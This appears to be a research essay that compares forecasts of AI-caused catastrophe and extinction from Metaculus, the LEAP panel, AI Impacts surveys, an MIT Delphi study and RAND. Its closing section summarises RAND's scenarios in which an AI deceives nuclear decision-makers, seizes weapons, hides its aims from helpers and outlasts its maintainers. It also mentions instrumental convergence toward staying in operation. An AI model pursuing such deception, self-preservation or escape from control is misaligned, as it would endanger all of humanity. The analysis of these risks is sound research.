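Metaculus has a separate question on whether AI will cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. It uses a but-for test, which counts the event only if it would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement during the preceding year. The AI-designed pathogen would probably pass this test, unless the terrorist released it more than a year after AI helped design it. In late 2025, forecasters gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the population to fall below 5,000. That is compatible with 2.6% for near-extinction, since a population of 400 million would have to shrink by another factor of 80,000 to reach 5,000. If we ignore the difference between the causal tests, the two figures imply that about two in five AI near-extinctions would reduce the population to below 5,000.

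More than one hazard could cause a catastrophe this century, even if each catastrophe has only one principal cause. A reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out that a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could each kill a tenth of humanity, and the questions cover any catastrophe by 2100, not just the first. The post combines the hazards as if they were independent, but notes that this is probably wrong because one catastrophe could make another worse. With its September 2023 figures, the total is 12.7% if the hazards are mutually exclusive and 12.2% if they are independent, so the choice makes little difference.

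### Why nobody can win by forecasting extinction

Metaculus awards points when a question is settled, but most of the Ragnarök questions may never be settled. If there is no catastrophe, nobody can say whether AI would have caused it. A companion question about the date of an AI catastrophe resolves as ambiguous if none occurs, so nobody is scored on it. If the forecasts in the chain are right, there is a 65% chance that the condition for the question about AI as the cause will never be met, and a 91% chance for the question about near-extinction. In the remaining cases, more than 800 million people have died within five years, and surviving forecasters would have more important concerns than their points.

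Unconditional questions about extinction have a different problem. If humanity survives, the people who gave low probabilities collect points, and if it doesn't, nobody does. Under a logarithmic score, for example, someone who believes that the chance of extinction is *p* and reports *q* can expect

(1 − *p*) × log(1 − *q*),

because the term that would have rewarded a high forecast is missing. That expression is largest when *q* is zero, whatever *p* is. A Metaculus commenter recommended exactly this strategy, half in jest.

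One commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* answers the joke by arguing that even a slight concern for accuracy would outweigh the reward for giving low numbers. By 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead or Metaculus will be gone, and a rough calculation in the discussion puts the chance that anybody benefits at about 1 in 10,000. This is a good answer to the charge that forecasters are lying, but it also means they have almost no reason to work hard on the question. The same commenter concedes that the incentive to give low numbers may matter over shorter periods.

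The distortion is more direct when people bet real or play money. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* notes that a bet on extinction can never pay, so traders have a reason to bet against it at any price. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction very likely, tried to avoid this with a Manifold market that closes before the date in question and returns everyone's stakes. Traders can profit only if the price moves in their favor before the market closes. In early 2025, the probability of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 was 13% in his market and 5% in a similar market with ordinary rules. The rules may explain the gap, but Yudkowsky's market may also have attracted people who agree with him. Like the tournament's reciprocal scoring, his method has the weakness of rewarding people for predicting what others will think.

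Weak incentives may be one reason Metaculus forecasts are hard to reconcile. In early 2025, its users put the existential risk from AGI at 50% if it arrived between 2025 and 2030, but gave only a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people this century. Even a 10% chance of AGI arriving by 2030 would imply 5 percentage points of existential risk from those years alone. Existential catastrophes that leave many people alive could explain the difference, or the questions may have attracted different forecasters.

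### What the LEAP panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025. The panel has over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that about half of the variation in the experts' early forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

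The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, with the usual threshold of a tenth of humanity dying within five years. They gave separate answers for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. It can outcompete any software engineer and compress years of research into weeks.

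| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute also divided each respondent's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk. The median AI share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

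Calculating the share separately for each panellist avoids two problems with the earlier forecasts. The AI risk and the total risk come from the same people, unlike on Metaculus, and there is no need to compare a sum of medians with a median total, as there was with the tournament. But a median share doesn't measure the size of the risk. A panellist who gives AI 0.1% out of a total of 0.15% has the same share as one who gives it 40% out of 60%.

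In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules first. Such warnings may well come, since the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. But under rapid progress, AI would already match the best humans by 2030, and the rules might come too late.

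### Whether the other risks change

AI's share of catastrophes can rise because AI becomes more dangerous or because other hazards become less dangerous. A forecaster who expected advanced AI to cure diseases and prevent wars would estimate a lower risk from other hazards under rapid AI progress, while one who expected it to destabilise nuclear deterrence might estimate a higher risk.

Under rapid progress, subtracting the 10% for AI from the 15% total leaves 5 points for other causes. The institute's summary has no matching total for slow progress, but AI's share allows a rough estimate. If AI's 2% is about 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7 points for other causes. On these figures, the risk from other causes is practically the same in both scenarios, and nearly all of the increase of about 8 points comes from AI.

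This test is weak, partly because the ratio of two medians need not equal the median ratio, although the two happen to agree under rapid progress. The figures are also rounded. If "2%" could mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and "roughly 30%" anything from 25% to 35%, the non-AI risk under slow progress could be anywhere from 3% to 7.5%. A proper test would subtract each panellist's AI risk from their total risk in both scenarios and check whether the difference usually rises or falls between them.

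If the non-AI risk really is constant, many panellists may well have had a fixed figure in mind for nuclear war, pandemics and the rest, and then added an amount for AI that depended on the scenario. They may also have counted any extra wars or pandemics that AI causes as AI-related, which would leave the non-AI figure unchanged by definition. The panel may instead think that AI's protective and harmful effects on other hazards cancel out, but that is less likely because it would be quite a coincidence.

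The panel's political forecasts make a constant remainder look odd. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Four of those eight, including the United States, have their own nuclear weapons. Changes of government on that scale would presumably raise or lower the risk of nuclear war.

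### The dispute over entanglement

Panellists who attributed a large share of catastrophes to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible cause of catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share to AI disagreed, and treated the main non-AI hazards as substantial risks on their own.

This dispute is partly about the actual risks and partly about how to count them. Suppose two panellists agree on the following risks, which add up to 15%.

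| Type of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI system causes it without anyone intending it | 5% |
| People cause it, with AI as a weapon or tool | 5% |
| AI plays no important part | 5% |

The two panellists have identical beliefs, but one puts AI's share at 67% by counting every catastrophe in which AI plays an important part, and the other puts it at 33% by counting only those that AI causes by itself. That gap is about as large as the one between the panel's medians for rapid and slow progress. The institute's summary doesn't make clear which count is right, because it describes the same event as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another.

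Neither count measures AI's but-for contribution, which is how much the total would fall without AI's harmful effects. If half of the catastrophes in the middle row would have happened with older tools, that contribution would be 7.5 points, or 50% of the total. The argument from entanglement is weak here because AI's presence in a catastrophe is not evidence that the catastrophe depended on it. By 2050 every army and hospital will probably use AI, as they all use electricity now, and we don't count nuclear war as a risk from electricity even though electricity would play a part in almost any nuclear war.

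Still, the sceptics can't rely on the fact that a hazard existed before AI, because AI could make it more likely. Nuclear weapons are 80 years old, but an AI system that gives a false warning of an attack could start a war that would not otherwise have happened. The risk from engineered pathogens is more likely to depend on AI, which could supply missing skills, than the risk from an asteroid impact. A single share for all hazards hides these differences, and asking how much of the risk from each hazard depends on AI would have been more informative.

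In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) avoid the dispute by analysing only futures in which AI takes over decision-making from humans. They acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would make the total risk from AI greater than their analysis assumes.

### Comparing slow and rapid progress

The forecasts describe what panellists would expect if they learned how fast AI had progressed, so they don't show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 2%. The institute says that the scenarios only partially identify the additional risk from rapid progress.

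Rapid progress might, for example, be a sign of an intense race between the United States and China. A policy that slowed AI but left the rivalry in place could then have a smaller effect than the 8-point difference.

The scenarios also stop at 2030, while the forecasts run to 2100. AI that is only a good assistant in 2030 could surpass everyone by 2045. In the previous wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The slow-progress scenario therefore can't stand in for a world without advanced AI, and the 8-point difference mostly reflects whether advanced AI arrives earlier or later.

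On this reading, the 2% is surprisingly low. Suppose three quarters of the slow futures still have AGI before 2100. Even if AGI caused every AI catastrophe in the slow futures, its risk after a late arrival would average only 2.7%, about a quarter of the risk under rapid progress. Perhaps the experts expect the extra decades of preparation to make AGI much safer. Metaculus users had a similar view in early 2025, when they put the existential risk at 50% if AGI arrived before 2030, 12% if it arrived between 2040 and 2060, and 8% if it arrived later in the century. But some panellists may have read "slow" as a description of the whole century, in which case their 2% leaves out most of the danger from AGI.

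### How likely each scenario is

Combining the scenario forecasts into a single estimate requires the probability of each scenario. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about when the rapid scenario would arrive, but the institute's summary of that wave gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It does report forecasts for AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The rapid scenario also requires mastery of physical tasks and would have to arrive nine years earlier, so these answers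 suggest a much lower probability for it.

The panel's first wave, in summer 2025, asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The institute originally reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. But experts with different beliefs could give the same answer. An expert who is certain that 23 out of 100 panellists will choose "rapid", and that most of the rest will choose "moderate", should answer 23%, despite being sure that "rapid" will lose the vote. An expert who sees a 23% chance that all 100 will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none will should also answer 23%, if the aim is to get the average right.

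The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake, but the answers are harder to correct. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others probably did too, since the description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages.

Even with proper probabilities, the published forecasts would not be enough, because Wave 9's summary covers only slow and rapid progress. If we nevertheless treat the 2025 answers as probabilities, moderate progress gets the remaining 49%. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is then

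28% × 2% + 49% × *m* + 23% × 10%,

where *m* is the unknown risk under moderate progress. If *m* lies between 2% and 10%, the result lies between 3.8% and 7.8%. A better calculation would do this for each panellist separately and then take the median.

AI's share also has to be weighted by how likely a catastrophe is in each scenario. A catastrophe is more than twice as likely under rapid progress, where AI's share is 67%, as under slow progress, where it is 30%, so more of the catastrophes would come from rapid progress. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, the average AI risk would be 6% and the average total risk about 10.8%, which makes AI's share 55%. Simply averaging the two shares would give about 49%.

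The 2025 answers are also out of date. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both Wave 1 and Wave 8, expectations of AI's importance by 2040 rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters on a ten-level scale. Progress has also been fast compared with the panel's forecasts. In Wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR reported a figure of just over 3 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Rapid progress probably deserves more weight than it did a year earlier, which would raise both the AI risk and AI's share of the total.

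### From catastrophe to extinction

A catastrophe that just meets LEAP's definition would leave over 7 billion people alive. The panel's 10% is therefore an upper limit on the chance, given rapid progress, that AI kills everyone within such a five-year period by 2100. The extinction risk could be much smaller. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median forecast for AI-caused extinction was 18% of their median for AI catastrophe, and the figure for AI experts was 25%. Applying these ratios to LEAP's forecasts gives an extinction risk of about 2% for rapid progress and 0.4% to 0.5% for slow progress.

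AI's share of extinctions could be much larger than its share of catastrophes. The superforecasters' figures imply that 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. If the 2% applied to all non-AI catastrophes, AI's 30% share of catastrophes under slow progress would become about 79% of extinctions, and its 67% share under rapid progress would become about 95%. These results are sensitive to the 2%. If "other" risks are as lethal as Metaculus users thought, and make up much of the non-AI share, AI's share of extinctions would be closer to its share of catastrophes.

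The 18% may not suit both scenarios, either. When the superforecasters gave it, most of them doubted that AGI would arrive by 2070, so many of the catastrophes they had in mind probably involved fairly limited systems. An AI that outperforms the best humans at both physical and mental work would be better able to find the last survivors, and would need them less.

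## Surveys of AI researchers and the wording of the question

The LEAP panellists estimated both the risk from AI and the total risk, so AI's share of the total can be calculated from their answers. Surveys of AI researchers usually cover only the risk from AI. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest, with 2,778 respondents, and asked randomly chosen groups differently worded questions about extinction. Its results can't be used to calculate AI's share of extinction risk, but comparing the groups' answers shows how much the wording alone can change an estimate.

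### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). The team found working email addresses for 18,459 of about 21,800 researchers, and 15% of those 18,459 took part. The team offered everyone $50 because a small trial had shown that the payment greatly increased the response rate. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI's dangers.

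In the peer-reviewed version of October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare 369 people who answered with 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not, and highly cited researchers were also less likely to answer. Most such characteristics had no clear link to people's views on advanced AI, so the imbalance may not matter much. It is harder to rule out that the two groups held different views. If the 85% who did not answer would have averaged 10% on the main extinction question, instead of the respondents' 16%, the average for everyone contacted would be about 11%.

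Only 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is some evidence that committed campaigners did not dominate the sample, but it also suggests that many answers were quick guesses. The team estimated that the whole survey took about 16 minutes, while participants in the 2022 tournament typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts.

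### Three versions of the extinction question

Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction. In the first, the team asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the second, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first but limited to the next 100 years. Everyone also answered a more general question about how good or bad the result would be, assuming that human-level AI would exist.

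| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human-level AI, if it exists, has an "extremely bad" impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

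AI advances could cause extinction through loss of control, but also through a war fought with AI weapons or a pathogen that someone designs with AI's help. A consistent person therefore can't give a higher probability to the second question, which covers only loss of control, than to the first, which covers AI advances in general. Yet the median answer to the second was twice as high.

Nobody saw both questions, so no individual respondent was inconsistent. But because the team assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have had similar opinions. Their means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and with groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A similar gap appeared in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, where the means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

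The medians do exaggerate the effect. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, and the middle respondent was close to the line between answering 5% and answering 10%. For the first question, 47% of people gave 10% or more, and for the second 51% did. That shift of four percentage points was enough to double the median, while the mean rose by only a fifth. (In one place Grace and colleagues describe these people as giving more than 10%, but this can't be right, since a majority above 10% would have pushed the second median above 10% too.)

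The second question may have drawn higher estimates because it describes a more vivid danger. People often judge a specific scenario more likely than the broad category that contains it. Or some respondents may have taken "human inability to control" to mean that humans have already lost control, and estimated only the probability that extinction or disempowerment follows. Someone who thinks a loss of control has a 20% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of leading to one of those outcomes if it does, could reasonably answer 50% if they read the question this way and 10% if they didn't.

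In principle, subtracting the second answer from the first should give the risk from AI that people still control, including AI-assisted pandemics and wars. With the mean answers, the result is −3.2 points. The respondents did not think this kind of risk was negligible, since 73% of those who answered another question said that AI letting dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses warranted substantial or extreme concern. But as Grace and colleagues point out, a person might be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, so these ratings can't replace the missing probability.

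The mean estimate for the next 100 years was 14.4%, slightly below the 16.2% with no time limit, as one would expect, though a gap of that size could easily be chance. At face value, the small gap suggests that researchers who expect AI to destroy or disempower humanity mostly expect it within a century.

### Assuming that human-level AI exists

For the general question, the team asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run impacts on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as the example of "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

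That mean is hard to reconcile with the 16.2% for the first extinction question. Assuming that powerful AI exists should normally raise the estimated risk, and in the 2022 tournament, assuming AGI by 2070 tripled the AI experts' figure. Here the estimate with the assumption is little more than half the one without it. If both averages were accurate and "extremely bad" covered everything in the extinction question, futures with human-level AI could contribute at most 9 points to the 16.2%. The other 7.2 points would have to come from futures in which AI never reaches human level but destroys or disempowers humanity anyway. Few respondents can have believed that, since their combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047.

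The format of the question is probably part of the reason. Respondents who divide 100% among five outcomes must consider how likely the good ones are, whereas a question about extinction alone draws attention only to extinction. Some respondents may also have classed permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad", particularly if they imagined a comfortable life under AI rule. Because the two kinds of question received similar answers, Grace and colleagues infer that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind involved extinction or comparable disempowerment. The medians fit that inference better than the means do.

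The two formats also showed different trends in researchers' concern between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the proportion of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for the first extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The estimated probability of human-level AI also depends on the wording. When the team asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, almost 70 years later than for human-level AI. The two milestones are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Yet the estimated probability of reaching the milestone this century is above 50% when the question is about human-level AI and below 50% when it is about occupations.

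Respondents forecasting human-level AI also had to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", which excludes futures where a nuclear war or a pandemic stops AI research. This is a sensible way to study the technology, but when hazards are connected, the chance that another catastrophe prevents human-level AI matters. If a respondent thought human-level AI was 90% likely by 2100 without disruption, and that there was a 10% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent it, their overall probability would be 81%. The extinction questions have no such assumption, so people who answered both kinds of question were considering a different set of futures for each.

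### Why the answers give no share

None of the four questions covers the total risk of extinction, so the answers don't determine AI's share. Two researchers might both answer that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction. If one thinks everything else adds one percentage point, AI accounts for 83% of the total. If the other thinks everything else adds 20 points, AI accounts for 20%.

Taking the total from another source doesn't work either, because the surveys cover different populations and outcomes. Experts in the 2022 tournament put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at about 6%. Dividing the AI researchers' median of 5% for the next 100 years by this figure gives a plausible-looking share of 83%, but dividing their mean of 14.4% by it gives an impossible 240%. The AI Impacts figure includes disempowerment and the tournament's total does not, so AI researchers' estimates for extinction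 alone could be well below the published ones.

As in the tournament, respondents had to decide for themselves whether a war between states competing to build AI would count. Because the team didn't ask for estimates of nuclear or pandemic risk, the data can't show whether people who gave high figures for AI were pessimistic about catastrophic risks in general, as tournament participants often were.

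Some other surveys mention another hazard, but only for comparison. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The comparison specifies how bad the catastrophe has to be, but not how likely nuclear war is. "Plausibly" is also vague, so a linguist who thought the chance was 2% could reasonably have agreed or disagreed. The 64% who disagreed may therefore have had much the same beliefs as many of the AI Impacts respondents.

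### More recent surveys

The AI Impacts figures are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, forum user AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer ones. Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. By the end of October, AI Impacts had published a guide to its methods on its blog but no results.

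Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI and let them answer in their own words. Karanam concludes that researchers are not especially concerned about an existential threat. That is reasonable as a claim about their priorities, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results. In 2023, 86% of AI Impacts respondents thought that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and more than half gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. A researcher with both views could easily name misinformation as the greater worry because it is already happening, and their answer would not show the probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes.

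Opinion on the speed of AI development may have changed more. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that over half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster progress. But AI Impacts asked what would make people optimistic, not what they wanted, and offered no option to stop. Differences in the wording or in who answered could explain some of the apparent change. A preference for slowing down also doesn't imply a particular probability of extinction, because somebody might want a slower pace to protect jobs, or because a 1% risk seems too high.

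Who answers can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard University gave the audience an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The paper suggests self-selection as the main reason, since people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried already. It also lists differences in the question, including an added remark about "unimpeded" AI development and a choice of probability ranges instead of a blank for a number. Nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

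### Familiarity with the arguments

Experts in the same field give very different probabilities even when they answer the same question. The standard deviation for the first AI Impacts question was 23 percentage points, larger than the mean, and seniority explains little of the variation.

Familiarity with the arguments may explain more. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with many different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal. It is a central argument for expecting a loss of control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. AI Impacts similarly found that respondents who had thought more about the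 subject gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

The surveys recorded knowledge and concern at the same time, so they can't show that learning about the arguments makes people worried, or that the unworried are simply uninformed. The link could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, while people who find the first few arguments weak tend to stop reading. A better test would teach randomly chosen researchers the main arguments on both sides and then compare their estimates with those of the rest.

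Still, the averages deserve less weight because of the respondents' low familiarity with the subject. Many AI researchers know how current systems work but have spent little time studying whether a more capable one could escape human control, or how well governments would respond, so their estimates of 5% or 16% draw on expertise in only part of the question. Estimating AI's share would also require knowledge of nuclear strategy and epidemiology, which AI researchers have no particular reason to have.

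### Twenty-four risks that can't be added up

In late 2025, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 separate risks from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, see how the rest of the group answered, and can then revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks each more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments continued as they were.

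These figures are far higher than most estimates of extinction, partly because "catastrophic" meant something much less severe. A risk qualified if, for example, it killed more than a million people, did over $100 billion of damage, as Hurricane Katrina did, or caused an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. An event that killed a million people would leave 99.99% of humanity alive, and the usual threshold for a global catastrophe is about 800 times as many deaths.

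Adding the 24 figures doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. For any set of hazards, that chance lies between the largest single probability and the sum. The table uses the minimum probability for each risk, which is 10% for those above 10% and 5% for the rest. MIT gives the 5% minimum for a second scenario, in which organisations and governments take cost-effective steps to reduce the risks, but it presumably also holds without those steps.

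| | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Risks above 10% | 18 | 5 |
| Other risks, each above 5% | 6 | 19 |
| Sum of the minimums | 210% | 145% |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe if the risks are independent | 89% | 78% |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe if the risks overlap completely | 10% | 10% |

For business as usual, the calculation under independence is

1 − (0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) = 89%.

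The panel's actual estimates are above the minimums, so they would give somewhat more than 89% under independence. Under complete overlap, they would give the largest single estimate.

The sum of 210% is the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic (2.1 out of 24), not a probability. It stays the same however strongly the risks are correlated. If they were independent, the world would probably suffer one, two or three of these catastrophes by 2030. If they overlapped completely, it would have a 90% chance of suffering none, but in the remaining 10% of futures an average of 21 would strike within five years. Neither extreme is believable, and the panel's published estimates don't show how strongly the risks are correlated.

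The risks, as defined, overlap considerably. One ruined election could count as false or misleading information, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and disinformation at scale. The list also separates dangerous AI capabilities from the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, though a pandemic made with AI's help would seem to involve both. Competitive dynamics, another listed risk, is a shared cause of several others, because companies in a race may neglect safety of every kind. The 24 rows are therefore closer to overlapping descriptions of how AI could go wrong than to separate events.

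Another reason to doubt the 89% is that the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The LEAP threshold is much lower for deaths and the same for money, and the period is about five times as long, yet the probability is lower. The comparison is imperfect because the Delphi study also counted intangible harms, and damage that accumulates gradually might not be an "event" in the LEAP question. MIT also reports means, which a few very worried panellists can raise, whereas the LEAP figure is a median.

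The scale could also have raised the Delphi estimates. Panellists divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what to expect might give each level 20%, which would put the chance of catastrophe well above 10% for every risk on the list. But the format can't be the whole explanation, since the AI Impacts respondents also had five categories and put an average of only 9% in the worst.

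Like the AI Impacts survey, the Delphi study has no estimate of total risk from all causes, so it can't be used to calculate AI's share of that risk. Its two scenarios are more useful than LEAP's slow and rapid progress in one respect. They differ in what governments and organisations choose to do, so the difference in estimated risk between them is the panel's estimate of what a policy would achieve. On that estimate, pragmatic steps would bring 13 of the 18 risks down to 10% or less. The other five would remain above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

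## When AI acts through other hazards: RAND's scenarios and the pandemic forecasts

Most AI surveys leave respondents to decide whether a pandemic made with AI's help counts as an AI disaster. Some researchers have studied such joint events directly. A RAND Corporation team examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but did not estimate probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much language models add to the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That death toll is about one eight-thousandth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

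### Whether AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed RAND's study, describes it in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They defined extinction as the death of every human, which excluded the collapse of civilisation. They examined whether AI could cause extinction and set aside whether it would try.

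RAND published its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team considered three ways AI could cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. None of the three led to extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, there would be too few to target everyone or to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

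The team was less sure about pathogens. It could not tell whether they were likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle for AI would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening.

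Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, since people could move toward the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledged that AI's contribution was unclear. AI's role is therefore least certain in the scenario that could most clearly kill everyone. If people could produce enough of these gases without AI, removing AI would do little to reduce the risk.

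In all three scenarios, AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help it while concealing what it was doing, and keep running after its human maintainers were gone. Vermeer says an AI missing any of these four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly create one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally. The need to run without people is a serious obstacle for present systems. If AI killed most of humanity, its power supply and data centres would almost certainly shut down before it could reach the survivors.

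Listing four requirements for extinction can make it seem less likely than it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some AI system will meet each requirement this century. If the requirements were independent, the chance of one system meeting all four would be 1 in 10,000. If the same system tended to meet all of them, the chance could be as high as 10%. Positive correlation lowers the total risk from separate hazards, because any one of them is enough to cause extinction, but it raises the risk here, because all four requirements must be met. The abilities to persuade people, operate machines and manage without human help would probably come from the same advances in AI, so treating them as independent would underestimate the risk. The remaining requirement, the aim of causing extinction, is less closely connected to the others.

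A person could also have that aim. The team concluded that extinction was implausible in its scenarios unless "an actor" intended it, and a human group with that intention could use AI to make up for skills it lacked.

### Why RAND gave no overall probability

The team tested only whether extinction was possible. To estimate its probability, the team would also have needed the chances that some actor would seek extinction, that this actor would meet the other requirements, and that nobody would stop it. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at between 0% and 10%, but that his team was sceptical of the value of these predictions for policy.

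Someone who accepts the study's nuclear analysis should give a very low probability to extinction after an AI-triggered nuclear war, though not necessarily zero, because the analysis could be wrong. The 2022 superforecasters' medians imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, a figure that may mostly reflect similar doubts.

### Unknown methods, combined attacks and loss of control

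In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It argues that people cannot predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. One reader replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe at least one other method.

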